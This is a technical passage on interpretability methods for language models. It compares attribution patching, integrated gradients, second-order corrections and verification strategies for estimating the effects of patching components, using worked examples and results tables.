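Exact patching can itself assign a component little importance when another component does the same job. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect within a single attention head as attention self-repair. If two positions receive most of the attention and have similar value vectors, lowering one position's attention score shifts attention to the other, and the head's output barely changes.

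The gradient has the same blind spot. Let wⱼ be the attention weight on position j and gⱼ the slope of M in that weight. The slope of M in the score at position j is

wⱼ Σₖ wₖ (gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the positions with substantial weight have the same g, every term in the sum is close to zero, and so is the slope, even though M depends heavily on those positions together.

Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) estimate what would happen if several interacting quantities changed at once. GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

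- It recalculates the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves the scores and makes the weights more even, and takes the slope from there.
- It treats the denominators in layer normalization as constants.
- It halves the gradient wherever two activations multiply each other: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two factors in a gated MLP.

A head with three positions illustrates the first change. Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0, the values are 1, 1 and 0, and M is the head's output. The patches lower one or both of the high scores to 0:

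| | One score lowered | Both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −0.009 | −0.324 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.018 | −0.036 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | −0.059 | −0.119 |

The higher temperature brings the estimate closer to the joint effect, but the estimate is still only about a third of that effect. For a single score, the higher temperature increases the error. The ordinary estimate is already twice the exact effect, and the modified one is nearly seven times as large.

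Edin and colleagues also removed the two largest attention scores together in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the modified gradient again matched the result better than the ordinary one did. They ran this test on cases they had selected for self-repair. Such cases occurred in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. They had no theoretical derivation for the temperature of 2 and chose it because it worked well for Gemma-2-2B on two text classification datasets.

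Whether the halving rule works also depends on which quantities change together. In one example, an activation X = 3 determines both a query, 4X = 12, and a key, 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero reduces the product by 180. The ordinary gradient estimates a reduction of 360, and halving that estimate gives the right answer.

But if the patched component supplies only the query, the ordinary estimate of 180 is exact and the halved one is 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other. Halving also fails for small patches, because it was designed for removing an activation entirely. Lowering X from 3 to 2.7 reduces the product by 34.2, but the ordinary estimate is 36 and the halved one is 18.

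Each change was tested by leaving it out and scoring the input words instead of internal components. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring words are removed together. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the higher softmax temperature, 0.37 without fixed denominators, and 0.09 without halving. The softmax change therefore contributed least on this task. Because comprehensiveness removes several words at once, it favours methods that estimate joint effects.

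For the effects of single heads, Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. These are some of the errors for the five heads with the largest exact effects:

| Model and task | Ordinary gradient | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 21.2% |
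| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 41.4% |

The last row is the one exception, and even there GIM was worse at identifying the most important heads. Zhang and Wang point out that Edin and colleagues designed GIM for finding connections that together reproduce a behaviour, so its poor performance on single heads doesn't count against that use. The result fits the examples above because a single head usually makes a small change to the residual stream, and fixed denominators and halved products can add errors when the change is small.

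In another comparison by Zhang and Wang, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM instead reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That reduction may mostly reflect the many heads with little effect, because on the five most important heads in the same model, GIM raised the error on factual prompts from 68.7% to 75.1%. The ordinary gradient is therefore better suited to estimating what happens when one head changes, and GIM to studying what several components do together.

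## Using several points or the second derivative

The repairs in the previous section all take the gradient at the original activation a, so their accuracy depends on how well the slope there represents the slope along the path to the replacement a′ = a + δ. A more general remedy is to track how M changes along that whole path. Integrated gradients does this by averaging the slope over several points. The second-order correction uses both the slope and how quickly it changes. Both methods can improve the estimate considerably, but for a single component they usually take more computation than an exact patch.

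### Averaging the gradient along a line

Move one component's activation in a straight line from a to a′, keep everything before and alongside it fixed, and let the later layers recompute. If t is the share of the way covered, the activation is a + tδ, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt.

The integral is the average gradient along the line times δ. It equals the exact effect for a patch of any size, even if the function has isolated kinks such as ReLU's. In practice, the experimenter averages the gradient over S points on the line and multiplies by δ, and the result approaches the exact effect as S grows. Attribution patching uses a single point at t = 0, while the method in the section on the evaluation point averages the slopes at the two endpoints.

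Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending the method, traces it to a 2004 economics paper. Sundararajan and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2017 to score inputs such as pixels. This use requires a baseline to start from, such as a black image, and Apollo Research knows of no principled way to choose one. In a patching experiment, the replacement value already serves as the baseline.

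The saturated attention weight from earlier shows what the extra points add. M is σ(a), a patch moves a from −6 to 2, and the exact effect is 0.878. The slope at −6 gave an estimate of only 0.020. Divide the line into four equal parts and take the slope at the middle of each:

| Activation | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.0066 | 0.0452 | 0.1966 | 0.1966 |

The average slope is 0.1113, and multiplying it by δ = 8 gives 0.890, an error of just over 1%.

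The error depends on the position of the points as well as their number. With eight parts, the slopes at the midpoints give 0.882, while the slopes at the start of each part give 0.820. For a smooth M, the error falls as 1/S² with midpoints but only as 1/S with starting points. Reports of integrated gradients should therefore state where the points lie.

### Moving one component or all of them

If each path moves only one component, every component needs its own S runs. Moving all the components of a layer together, or moving the input, takes only S forward and backward passes in total, because each backward pass gives the gradient for every component. But the resulting scores no longer estimate the effect of patching one component.

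The AND and OR gates from earlier show the difference. Both inputs x and y go from 1 to 0, so each equals 1 − t on the joint path. The slope with respect to x is y = 1 − t for AND and 1 − y = t for OR. Both slopes average ½ over the path.

| Score for x | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of replacing x alone | −1 | 0 |
| Path for x alone | −1 | 0 |
| Joint path for x and y | −½ | −½ |

The joint path gives the same scores for both gates, although x is indispensable in AND and redundant in OR. But its scores for x and y add up to −1, the whole change in M, a property called completeness. The exact effects add up to −2 for AND and 0 for OR. Apollo Research treats completeness as a requirement for any attribution method, though a commenter on the post doubts that anyone needs it. EAP-IG, a method for scoring connections, also uses a joint path.

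Moving the input changes the meaning of the score further, because hidden activations then need not move in straight lines. Dhamdhere and colleagues define a neuron's conductance as the slope of the output with respect to the neuron, multiplied by the neuron's own rate of change and integrated along the input's path. On their example of saturation, where the gradient at the end of the path is zero, conductance gives the neuron its full importance of 1. But suppose that a neuron's activation is 4t(1 − t), so that it rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, while the slope of M with respect to it grows as t. Its conductance is

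∫₀¹ t(4 − 8t) dt = −⅔,

even though its activation is the same on both inputs and patching it would change nothing.

In their test on image recognition, conductance correlated less closely with the effect of removing single filters (0.79) than gradient times activation did (0.92), but it was better at finding filters that distinguish classes of images. Classifiers that used only the five highest-scoring filters were right 69% of the time when the filters were scored by conductance and 57% when they were scored by gradient times activation.

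### Adding the second derivative

The main error of a first-order estimate is often the quadratic term, so one can calculate this term and add it:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀH(a)δ.

The full Hessian H would be unmanageable. For an activation of 4,096 numbers it has almost 17 million entries. But the formula needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass supplies:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇M(a) and have the software keep the record of that calculation.
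2. Multiply g by δ, treating δ as a constant, to get the single number g·δ.
3. Run a backward pass from this number to a. The result is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the ordinary estimate.

Zhang and Wang call this the Hessian-vector-product correction. It removes the error in an example from the section on errors, in which one component carries both inputs of M = xy and a patch changes both from 1 to 0. The gradient is (y, x) and δ is (−1, −1), so the ordinary estimate is −2. The number in step 2 is −y − x, whose gradient is (−1, −1). The dot product with δ is 2, half of that is 1, and the corrected estimate is −2 + 1 = −1, the exact effect. The correction is exact here because the third derivatives of M are zero.

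Unlike the ordinary gradient, this correction doesn't come for all components at once. Step 2 uses the δ of one component. If the experimenter instead adds up g·δ over all components and runs one backward pass from the sum, component i receives

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The second part consists of interactions with other components, which are not part of the effect of a single patch. If x and y are separate components in the AND example, the ordinary estimate for x, −1, is exact, but the batched correction changes it to −½, the score from the joint path. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version of this kind, which takes two backward passes per prompt regardless of the number of components. They present its results as corrections for single components, which is justified only when the interactions are negligible.

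Averaging over random signs can remove the interactions. The experimenter multiplies each component's δ by +1 or −1 at random, runs the batched calculation, and multiplies each component's result by the same sign. This leaves the component's own curvature unchanged, while the interactions are equally likely to be added or subtracted. Zhang and colleagues measured the noise in this method for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the John and Mary task. The noise from a single draw was typically 5.8 times as large as a head's own curvature with 32 heads, and 77 times as large with all 1,152. Noise falls with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to the size of the curvature for all 1,152 heads would take about 6,000 draws, which is more computation than patching every head exactly.

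### Taking several second-order steps

For the sigmoid, the quadratic term at −6 is 0.079, so the correction raises the estimate only from 0.020 to 0.098. When patching in the reverse direction, from 2 to −6, the correction makes the estimate worse. The slope at 2 gives 0.840, which is nearly right, but the curve bends sharply there, so the quadratic term adds 2.56 and brings the estimate to 3.40, nearly four times the exact effect.

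Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K equal steps. At the start of each, they compute a new gradient and a new second derivative:

Δ ≈ Σₖ [∇M(aₖ₋₁)·δ/K + ½ δᵀH(aₖ₋₁)δ/K²], with aₖ₋₁ = a + (k − 1)δ/K.

If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L₃, a step of length ‖δ‖/K has an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³). There are K steps, so the total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), and doubling K divides this bound by four.

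The table compares these rules on the sigmoid:

| Rule | Backward passes | Estimate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at −6 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.859 |
| One second-order step from −6 | 2 | 0.098 | 0.780 |
| One second-order step from 2 | 2 | 3.40 | 2.52 |
| Four second-order steps from −6 | 8 | 0.949 | 0.071 |
| Four midpoint slopes | 4 | 0.890 | 0.012 |
| Eight midpoint slopes | 8 | 0.882 | 0.003 |

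For a patch this large, computing gradients at several points improves the estimate more than adding the second derivative at one point. Midpoint gradients are also more accurate here than second-order steps, and they need half as many backward passes.

That advantage isn't specific to the sigmoid. Under the same assumption about L₃, the error of S midpoint slopes is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24S²). K second-order steps take as many backward passes as 2K midpoint slopes, but the bound for the slopes is L₃‖δ‖³/(96K²), one sixteenth of the bound for the steps. For example, with M = a³, a = 1 and δ = 0.5, the exact effect is 2.375. One second-order step gives 2.25 and two midpoint slopes give 2.367, so the step's error is exactly 16 times as large.

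### Results on language models

One second-order step works well on typical components. In Zhang and Wang's measurements across several models, it reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.1–7.4% to 0.5–1.3%. For neurons scored before the activation function, the error fell from about 33–35% to 12–16%, and for the residual stream from 42–45% to about 14%. The step barely changed the error for neurons scored after the activation function, which was already small.

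The summary of their findings attaches the reductions for heads, 72–90%, to the five heads with the largest exact effects. Their detailed results show that these percentages describe the median. For the five most important heads, the picture is more mixed:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
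| Qwen2.5-1.5B, John and Mary | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, John and Mary | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
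| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

Five steps reduce the error by more than four fifths for GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B on the John and Mary task. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches in that model are too large for one expansion, much like the step from 2 on the sigmoid. An experimenter who can run only one step should therefore compare its results with some exact patches before correcting all the estimates.

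The corrections also help the estimates identify the most important heads. On Greater-Than with GPT-2 small, uncorrected estimates found on average 70.1% of the five most important heads. One step raised this to 72.5%, integrated gradients to 73.0%, and five steps to 83.2%. On Pythia-410M the increase was smaller, from 76.0% to 79.6% with five steps. In the John and Mary circuit, attribution patching ranked L4H11 27th, and one step moved it to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th.

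Zhang and Wang compared five second-order steps with integrated gradients, using ten backward passes per head for each method. The difference was not statistically significant on seven of nine tasks, including Greater-Than with GPT-2 small, where the gap was almost 10 percentage points. The second-order steps did better on the other two, the John and Mary sentences with GPT-2 small and with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 0.3 and 0.2 points.

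### An error that more points do not remove

All five factual tasks improve little. Slow convergence is an unlikely explanation. Five second-order steps and ten gradients are different numerical rules, so their errors would probably differ if they were still far from the integral. On the three factual tasks with results for both, the errors are within 0.5 points of each other, at 32%, 41% and 64%. This suggests that both have nearly reached the integral. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals the exact effect, so it should leave no error.

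The results for Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task support the same conclusion. Integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. If the error came from using too few midpoints, it should have fallen to about a twelfth. Zhang and Wang emphasize that five second-order steps had a lower error, 18.0%, than 35 gradients, which took 3.5 times as much computation. But ten gradients had a lower error than either, so the comparison mainly shows that the additional points didn't help.

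It seems more likely that the estimates and the exact measurements differ in some detail, such as the text positions at which they replace the head's output, than that both rules missed the same abrupt jump in M. If they do differ, part of the large error of uncorrected attribution patching on factual prompts also comes from this mismatch rather than from linearization. An experimenter can test for a mismatch by running the model at the end of the path, t = 1, where the change in M should equal the change from the exact patch up to rounding.

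An independent replication would be especially useful on this point. Zhang and colleagues tested both corrections again, on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, but that study isn't independent because Zhang and Wang both co-wrote it as well. It can still provide some evidence about running time.

### What the corrections cost

Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes for the same heads. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, exact patching needs a thirtieth of the computation, or roughly 20 GPU-hours instead of 25 GPU-days. A commenter on Apollo Research's post raises the same objection, and someone concedes in reply that one ablation takes less computation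 for a single interaction. Integrated gradients can save computation when a single path yields many scores at once, such as the strengths of all the connections between two layers.

Five second-order steps have the same problem. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for them, as many as for ten-point integrated gradients, yet the study reports results for these steps on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and Wang explain that each step reuses local curvature information, but their published algorithm computes the gradient and the second derivative again at every step. Batching all the heads would make the steps take little computation, but it would add the interaction terms. The accuracy and the low computation may therefore come from different versions of the method.

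Zhang and colleagues measured the time on layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons. These are the averages for the John and Mary task, where the error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects:

| Method | Neurons corrected or patched | Seconds per layer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0.3 | 1.47% |
| One second-order step | 256 | 18.7 | 1.32% |
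| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 256 | 147 | 1.31% |
| Five second-order steps | 256 | 169 | 1.31% |
| Exact patching | 14,336 | 125 | 0% |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. A single second-order step took about eight times as long per neuron as an exact patch, and 15 and 19 times as long on the two other tasks. Other software might narrow the gap, but an exact patch needs no backward pass and has no approximation error, so it is the better way to measure one component's effect on one prompt.

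## Dividing a budget between estimates and exact measurements

Experimenters usually combine gradient estimates with exact patches in the following way:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Rank the components by the absolute value of the estimate.
3. Patch them exactly, starting at the top of the list, until the budget runs out.
4. Rank the measured components again by their exact effects.

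Kramár and colleagues call the third step verification. Sun and colleagues replace a model's weights instead of its activations, but they divide the work in the same way. They screen the neurons with first-order scores and test the heads and the highest-ranked candidates with exact replacements.

### What the checks can and cannot find

For the John and Mary sentence, patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each of the 15 positions takes 2,160 forward passes. The gradient estimate takes the equivalent of 4 forward passes, and checking the 100 highest-ranked candidates takes another 100. The total of 104 is about 5% of 2,160.

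The estimate saves less computation if the experimenter skips the first ten positions, where every effect is zero. The remaining 720 patches take about seven times as many passes as the estimate and checks, instead of about 21 times. Both ratios stay the same when the scores are averages over many sentence pairs. For 120 pairs, the estimate and 100 checks per pair take 12,480 passes, compared with 259,200 for patching everything, including the first ten positions.

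Exactly measuring the heads with the highest estimates catches false positives but misses false negatives. If a head has an estimated effect of 0.8 and an exact effect of 0.05, it ranks near the top, and patching it reveals the error in one forward pass. If a head has an estimated effect of 0.01 and an exact effect of 0.8, it ranks too low to be patched, and the error goes unnoticed. Lengthening the list helps only if the head is among the next candidates. The smallest estimate on the list also doesn't limit the exact effects of heads further down, because the estimation errors are of unknown size.

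The experimenter could use some of the checks on randomly chosen heads from the rest of the list. This shows the typical size of the errors there, but it is a poor way to find a rare large error. With 20 random checks among the remaining 2,060 heads, the chance of hitting one particular missed head is about 1%.

### The cost of finding the largest effects

False negatives determine how many forward passes verification takes. Kramár and colleagues measure this with the cost of verified recall, which is the total number of forward passes needed to estimate all the effects and then patch components in order of estimated effect until the K components with the largest exact effects have all been patched. In the GPT-2 small example from Zhang and Wang, head L4H11 has the seventh-largest exact effect but ranks 27th by estimate. Verifying the top seven therefore takes at least 27 checks plus the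 estimate, for a total of 31 passes, compared with 7 if the components were already sorted by exact effect.

Kramár and colleagues compared search methods by this measure on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored neurons and the parts of attention heads at single positions, in separate tests. Three tests used one input pair each: the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, a sentence of the John and Mary type, and two unrelated fragments of ordinary text. One more test averaged over 120 pairs of the John and Mary type, and another over 100 pairs in which the model must choose "a" or "an" before a noun such as "boat" or "apple".

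The rival methods use only forward passes. Apart from patching components one by one in random order, they all patch groups and assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Suppose that only one of 2,160 components has any effect:

| Search method | Procedure | Cost of finding the component |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Patch one component at a time | About 1,080 passes on average |
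| Blocks of 20 | Patch each block, then each member of the strongest block | 108 passes, then up to 20 |
| Hierarchical search | Patch three large groups, divide the strongest into three, and repeat | 21 passes |
| Random subsets | Patch many random subsets and compare the runs that include a component with those that don't | Depends on the noise |
| Gradient estimate | Patch the component with the largest estimate | 5 passes if the ranking is right |

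Hierarchical search looks efficient here because all the other components do nothing. In a real network, each large group contains many small effects, which can hide an important one. Two large effects with opposite signs can also cancel if they are in the same group. Blocks and hierarchical search have to start again for each input pair. The random-subset method can use a different pair for each subset, so it is better suited to estimating averages over many input pairs.

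All the group methods found the largest effects with less computation than patching in random order, and attribution patching needed the least. Kramár and colleagues graph the relative amounts of computation without stating the values, but they report that attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated fragments than on the matched prompts. This suggests that it doesn't depend on a carefully matched pair. When they required only 90% of the K largest components instead of all of them, the remaining false negatives of AtP\*, their repaired version of attribution patching, were a small minority. A few badly underestimated components can thus account for much of the computation in a complete search.

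To compare methods across models, they also combine the compute needed for each value of K into one number. They divide each amount by K, the amount the oracle would need, and take a geometric mean in which each K has weight 1/K. This gives a large weight to the compute needed to find the first few components, so methods that need a lot of compute to start do badly.

Suppose that in a 12-layer network, the ordinary estimate takes 4 passes and ranks the three most important components 1st, 2nd and 6th. GradDrop, the repair that blocks one layer at a time, ranks them 1st, 2nd and 3rd but takes 28 passes before any exact measurements begin.

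| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Combined relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 5 | 6 | 10 | 4.0 |
| With GradDrop | 29 | 30 | 31 | 20 |

GradDrop has the perfect ranking but appears to need five times as much compute. The compute it needs up front would hardly matter in a search that checks thousands of neurons. Kramár and colleagues therefore advise looking at the compute needed to find the number of components one wants.

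The comparison covers only one model family and a few sets of prompts, because finding the true ranking requires patching every component. It also leaves out false positives, since verification removes them. Someone who plans to use the estimates without checking them can therefore learn little from it.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

Random subsets can also show how large an effect the checks may have missed. The experimenter sets aside the components at the top of the list and patches random subsets of the rest, including each component with a small probability. Kramár and colleagues used 1% or 3% because they found that larger subsets did worse. They estimated each component's effect by subtracting the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. Each run therefore contributes to the estimate for every component.

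The difference between the two averages equals the component's own effect if effects add up. If components interact in pairs, the difference is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions. For the OR gate from earlier, replacing either input alone changes nothing, but replacing both lowers the output by 1. With p = 0.03, the method estimates each input's effect as −0.03 instead of 0. A smaller p reduces this bias, but fewer runs then replace any given component, so the estimate is noisier.

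The noise determines how large the true effect could still be. Suppose that 1,000 runs include a component 30 times, that the average effect is 0.52 with it and 0.50 without it, and that the standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.1²/30 + 0.1²/970) = 0.0185.

Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, then rules out effects above 0.02 + 2.46 × 0.0185 = 0.066 at 99% confidence. With a hundred times as many runs, the bound falls to 0.024.

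Kramár and colleagues repeat this test for every unchecked component and take the largest bound. They need no correction for the number of tests, because every component must pass before they claim that all effects are below the bound. But more components make the bound looser, since the largest of many noisy differences tends to be large by chance.

They applied the method to Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP\* estimates. In a test on one input pair, the bound revealed the largest missed effect reasonably early. In a test averaged over many pairs, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. This test also took far less computation than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

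The bound applies to the average signed effect, so a component whose effects cancel across inputs passes the test easily. The test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and interactions are small. Kramár and colleagues found the first assumption mostly reasonable on inspection, but suggest resampling the runs (a bootstrap test) as a more reliable alternative that requires more computation.

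### Correcting only the flagged estimates

Zhang and Wang propose a different way to divide the budget, called Screen–Flag–Fix. The experimenter estimates every effect, flags the estimates whose reliability score R reaches a threshold τ, and adds the second-order correction only to those. For the heads of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, correcting those flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation. Choosing heads by score also worked much better than choosing them at random.

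They prove that the error in the sum of the separate effects is at most τ times the total size of the unflagged estimates, plus the third-order terms for all components. For example, if the unflagged estimates have a total size of 5, a threshold of τ = 0.1 limits their second-order error to 0.5.

The threshold of 0.1 did well on one model and one task. At 0.3, the threshold that they recommend for detecting failures, the procedure corrected much less:

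| Model | Components flagged | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

Correcting every attention head reduced the median error in these models by 72% to 90%. A median understates the benefit of a procedure that leaves most components uncorrected, but the gap shows that the 97% can't be assumed.

A more basic problem with the reported compute is that the 28% cannot include calculating the reliability score separately for each head, which would take the full compute by itself. The score contains the same quadratic term that the correction adds, so once the score is calculated, the correction takes only a single addition. A batched calculation takes much less compute, but it mixes in the interactions between components.

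Calculating a separate score for every head isn't worthwhile, because each one takes longer than an exact patch. An approximate score that is quick to compute could still help decide which components to patch exactly. For example, the exact score flags L4H11 despite its low estimate, so an experimenter who reserved a few checks for flagged heads further down the list could find it.

### Using a few exact measurements to correct the rest

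An exact patch also shows how wrong the estimate was. If other components have similar errors, the experimenter can use this information to correct estimates they never check. Zhang and colleagues built a method on this idea in October 2026, called Guided-AP. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate and divide them into eight equal groups.
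3. Choose eight neurons at random from each group and patch these 64 exactly.
4. Subtract the estimate from the exact effect for each of them, and take the median of the 64 errors.
5. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among those not yet measured.
6. Keep the exact effects for all 256 measured neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

Suppose five measured neurons have errors of −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.90. The median error is −0.03, so adding it to an unmeasured neuron's estimate of 0.10 gives a corrected value of 0.07. Adding the mean error of −0.204 would instead give −0.104, because one neuron has an extreme error.

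The random sample uses up checks that could have gone to neurons with large estimates. Zhang and colleagues express the trade-off as an identity. Compared with spending everything on the largest estimates, the reduction in total absolute error is

H − E − C.

H is how much the best common shift would reduce the error for the unmeasured neurons. E is the loss from estimating that shift with a sample, and C is the error that the displaced checks would have removed. The method is worthwhile if most errors have the same sign and similar sizes, which makes H large and E small.

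A sample of 64 errors gives a rough estimate of the median error. By the paper's formula, the sample's median has at least a 95% probability of falling between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all the errors. On Gemma-2-9B, the estimated shift gave 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best shift. Samples of 32 worked about as well as samples of 64, and samples of 128 were not consistently better.

They compared Guided-AP with verification alone, giving both the same running time. The tasks were John and Mary sentences, factual statements, and subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose the verb form that fits the subject. The method reduced the mean absolute error by:

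| Model | Neurons per layer | John and Mary | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The Gemma results cover 100 prompts per task and three layers. The results for Qwen3-32B cover only 10 to 40 prompts.

The sample has to be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead applied the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates to the rest, the error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On Gemma-2-9B it nearly doubled for the John and Mary sentences. Neurons with large estimates have atypical errors, so the errors found in ordinary verification don't reliably indicate the errors in the unchecked estimates.

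Part of the shared error may come from rounding rather than curvature. Every exact effect is a difference from the same clean score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all the effects equally, and Guided-AP would learn this shift too. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the results with a more precise calculation of the final output, the gain fell from 17.4% to 10.1% for the John and Mary sentences on Gemma-2-9B, and from 17.5% to 8.2% for facts on Qwen3-32B. Guided-AP's correction still helped in every case, but the smaller gains show that numerical precision matters when each layer has thousands of tiny effects.

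### When the correction is worth having

The percentages above are reductions in an error that was already small. On a subset of 30 factual prompts with Gemma-2-9B, the summed error was 1.8% of the summed effects for plain attribution patching, 1.7% after verification and 1.2% with Guided-AP. Both verification and Guided-AP found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same number to all unmeasured estimates preserves their order, though it can change which are largest in absolute value, so the correction does not fix the estimate for a badly underestimated neuron. It suits someone who needs accurate values for the whole layer.

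Neurons with the same activation on both inputs should keep their estimate of zero. Their exact effect is also zero, so adding the common shift would introduce an error.

Whether the correction saves time depends on how much accuracy is necessary. With a target of 1% for the average relative error on Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| Task | Error with Guided-AP | Seconds per layer | Checks needed by verification alone | Seconds per layer |
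|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Facts | 1.20% | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

Guided-AP was 7.9 times as fast on the John and Mary sentences but missed the target on facts. On subject–verb agreement, verification alone reached the target in a third of the time. With a target of 2%, the uncorrected estimates were good enough on all three tasks.

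### Errors that recur across inputs

A component that is overestimated on one prompt is often overestimated on similar ones. Zhang and colleagues use this pattern in a second version of Guided-AP, which they tested on all 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B and all 784 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each task and model, and evaluated the result on 100 other prompts.

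The measured errors can correct the estimate of a head's average effect. The experimenter averages the head's gradient estimates over the new prompts and adds its mean error from the calibration prompts, without patching the new prompts. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error in the estimated averages by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5. The measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, so a few heads must have caused most of the error.

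The same correction made the averages for John and Mary sentences 52% worse on Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the measurements. On each calibration prompt, they patched the 32 heads with the largest estimates, so they measured many heads only on prompts where those heads had unusually large estimates. Suppose a head has an error of 0.5 on one prompt in ten, where its estimate is large, and −0.01 on the others. Its average error is 0.041, but the calibration measurements average 0.5. Adding 0.5 makes the average error about eleven times as large. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Measuring the chosen heads on randomly selected prompts would avoid this bias.

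The calibration can also help choose which heads to check on each new prompt. This requires the typical size of a head's error instead of its average error. If the error is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the others, the average correction is zero, but the head is worth checking every time. Guided-AP predicts the size of the error from the head's identity and its current estimate, then checks the heads with the largest predicted errors.

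The gains from this were small and unreliable. Zhang and colleagues projected the computation needed to analyze 10,000 prompts and compared the method with verifying the largest estimates using the same total computation. With 16 checks per prompt, the error on John and Mary sentences fell by 12% on Qwen3-8B but rose by 29% on Qwen2.5. On prompts about facts, it rose by about a fifth on both models, because the largest estimates already had the largest errors.

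The benefit of calibration outweighs the extra computation only over many prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, ordinary verification was better in every comparison. In the cases where correcting the averages helps at all, it makes up for the extra computation after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. Choosing the checks by predicted error takes between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to do so with 16 checks per prompt, counting a variant that learns from second derivatives. These figures are projections from computation and errors measured on 100 prompts, so the savings remain untested in analyses of these larger sizes.

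### Choosing how to spend the budget

How to divide the budget depends mainly on the number of components and on whether the experimenter wants to find the largest effects or know all of them accurately.

| Situation | Approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few components and few inputs, such as 144 whole heads on ten pairs | Measure everything | Takes 1,460 forward passes and leaves no approximation error |
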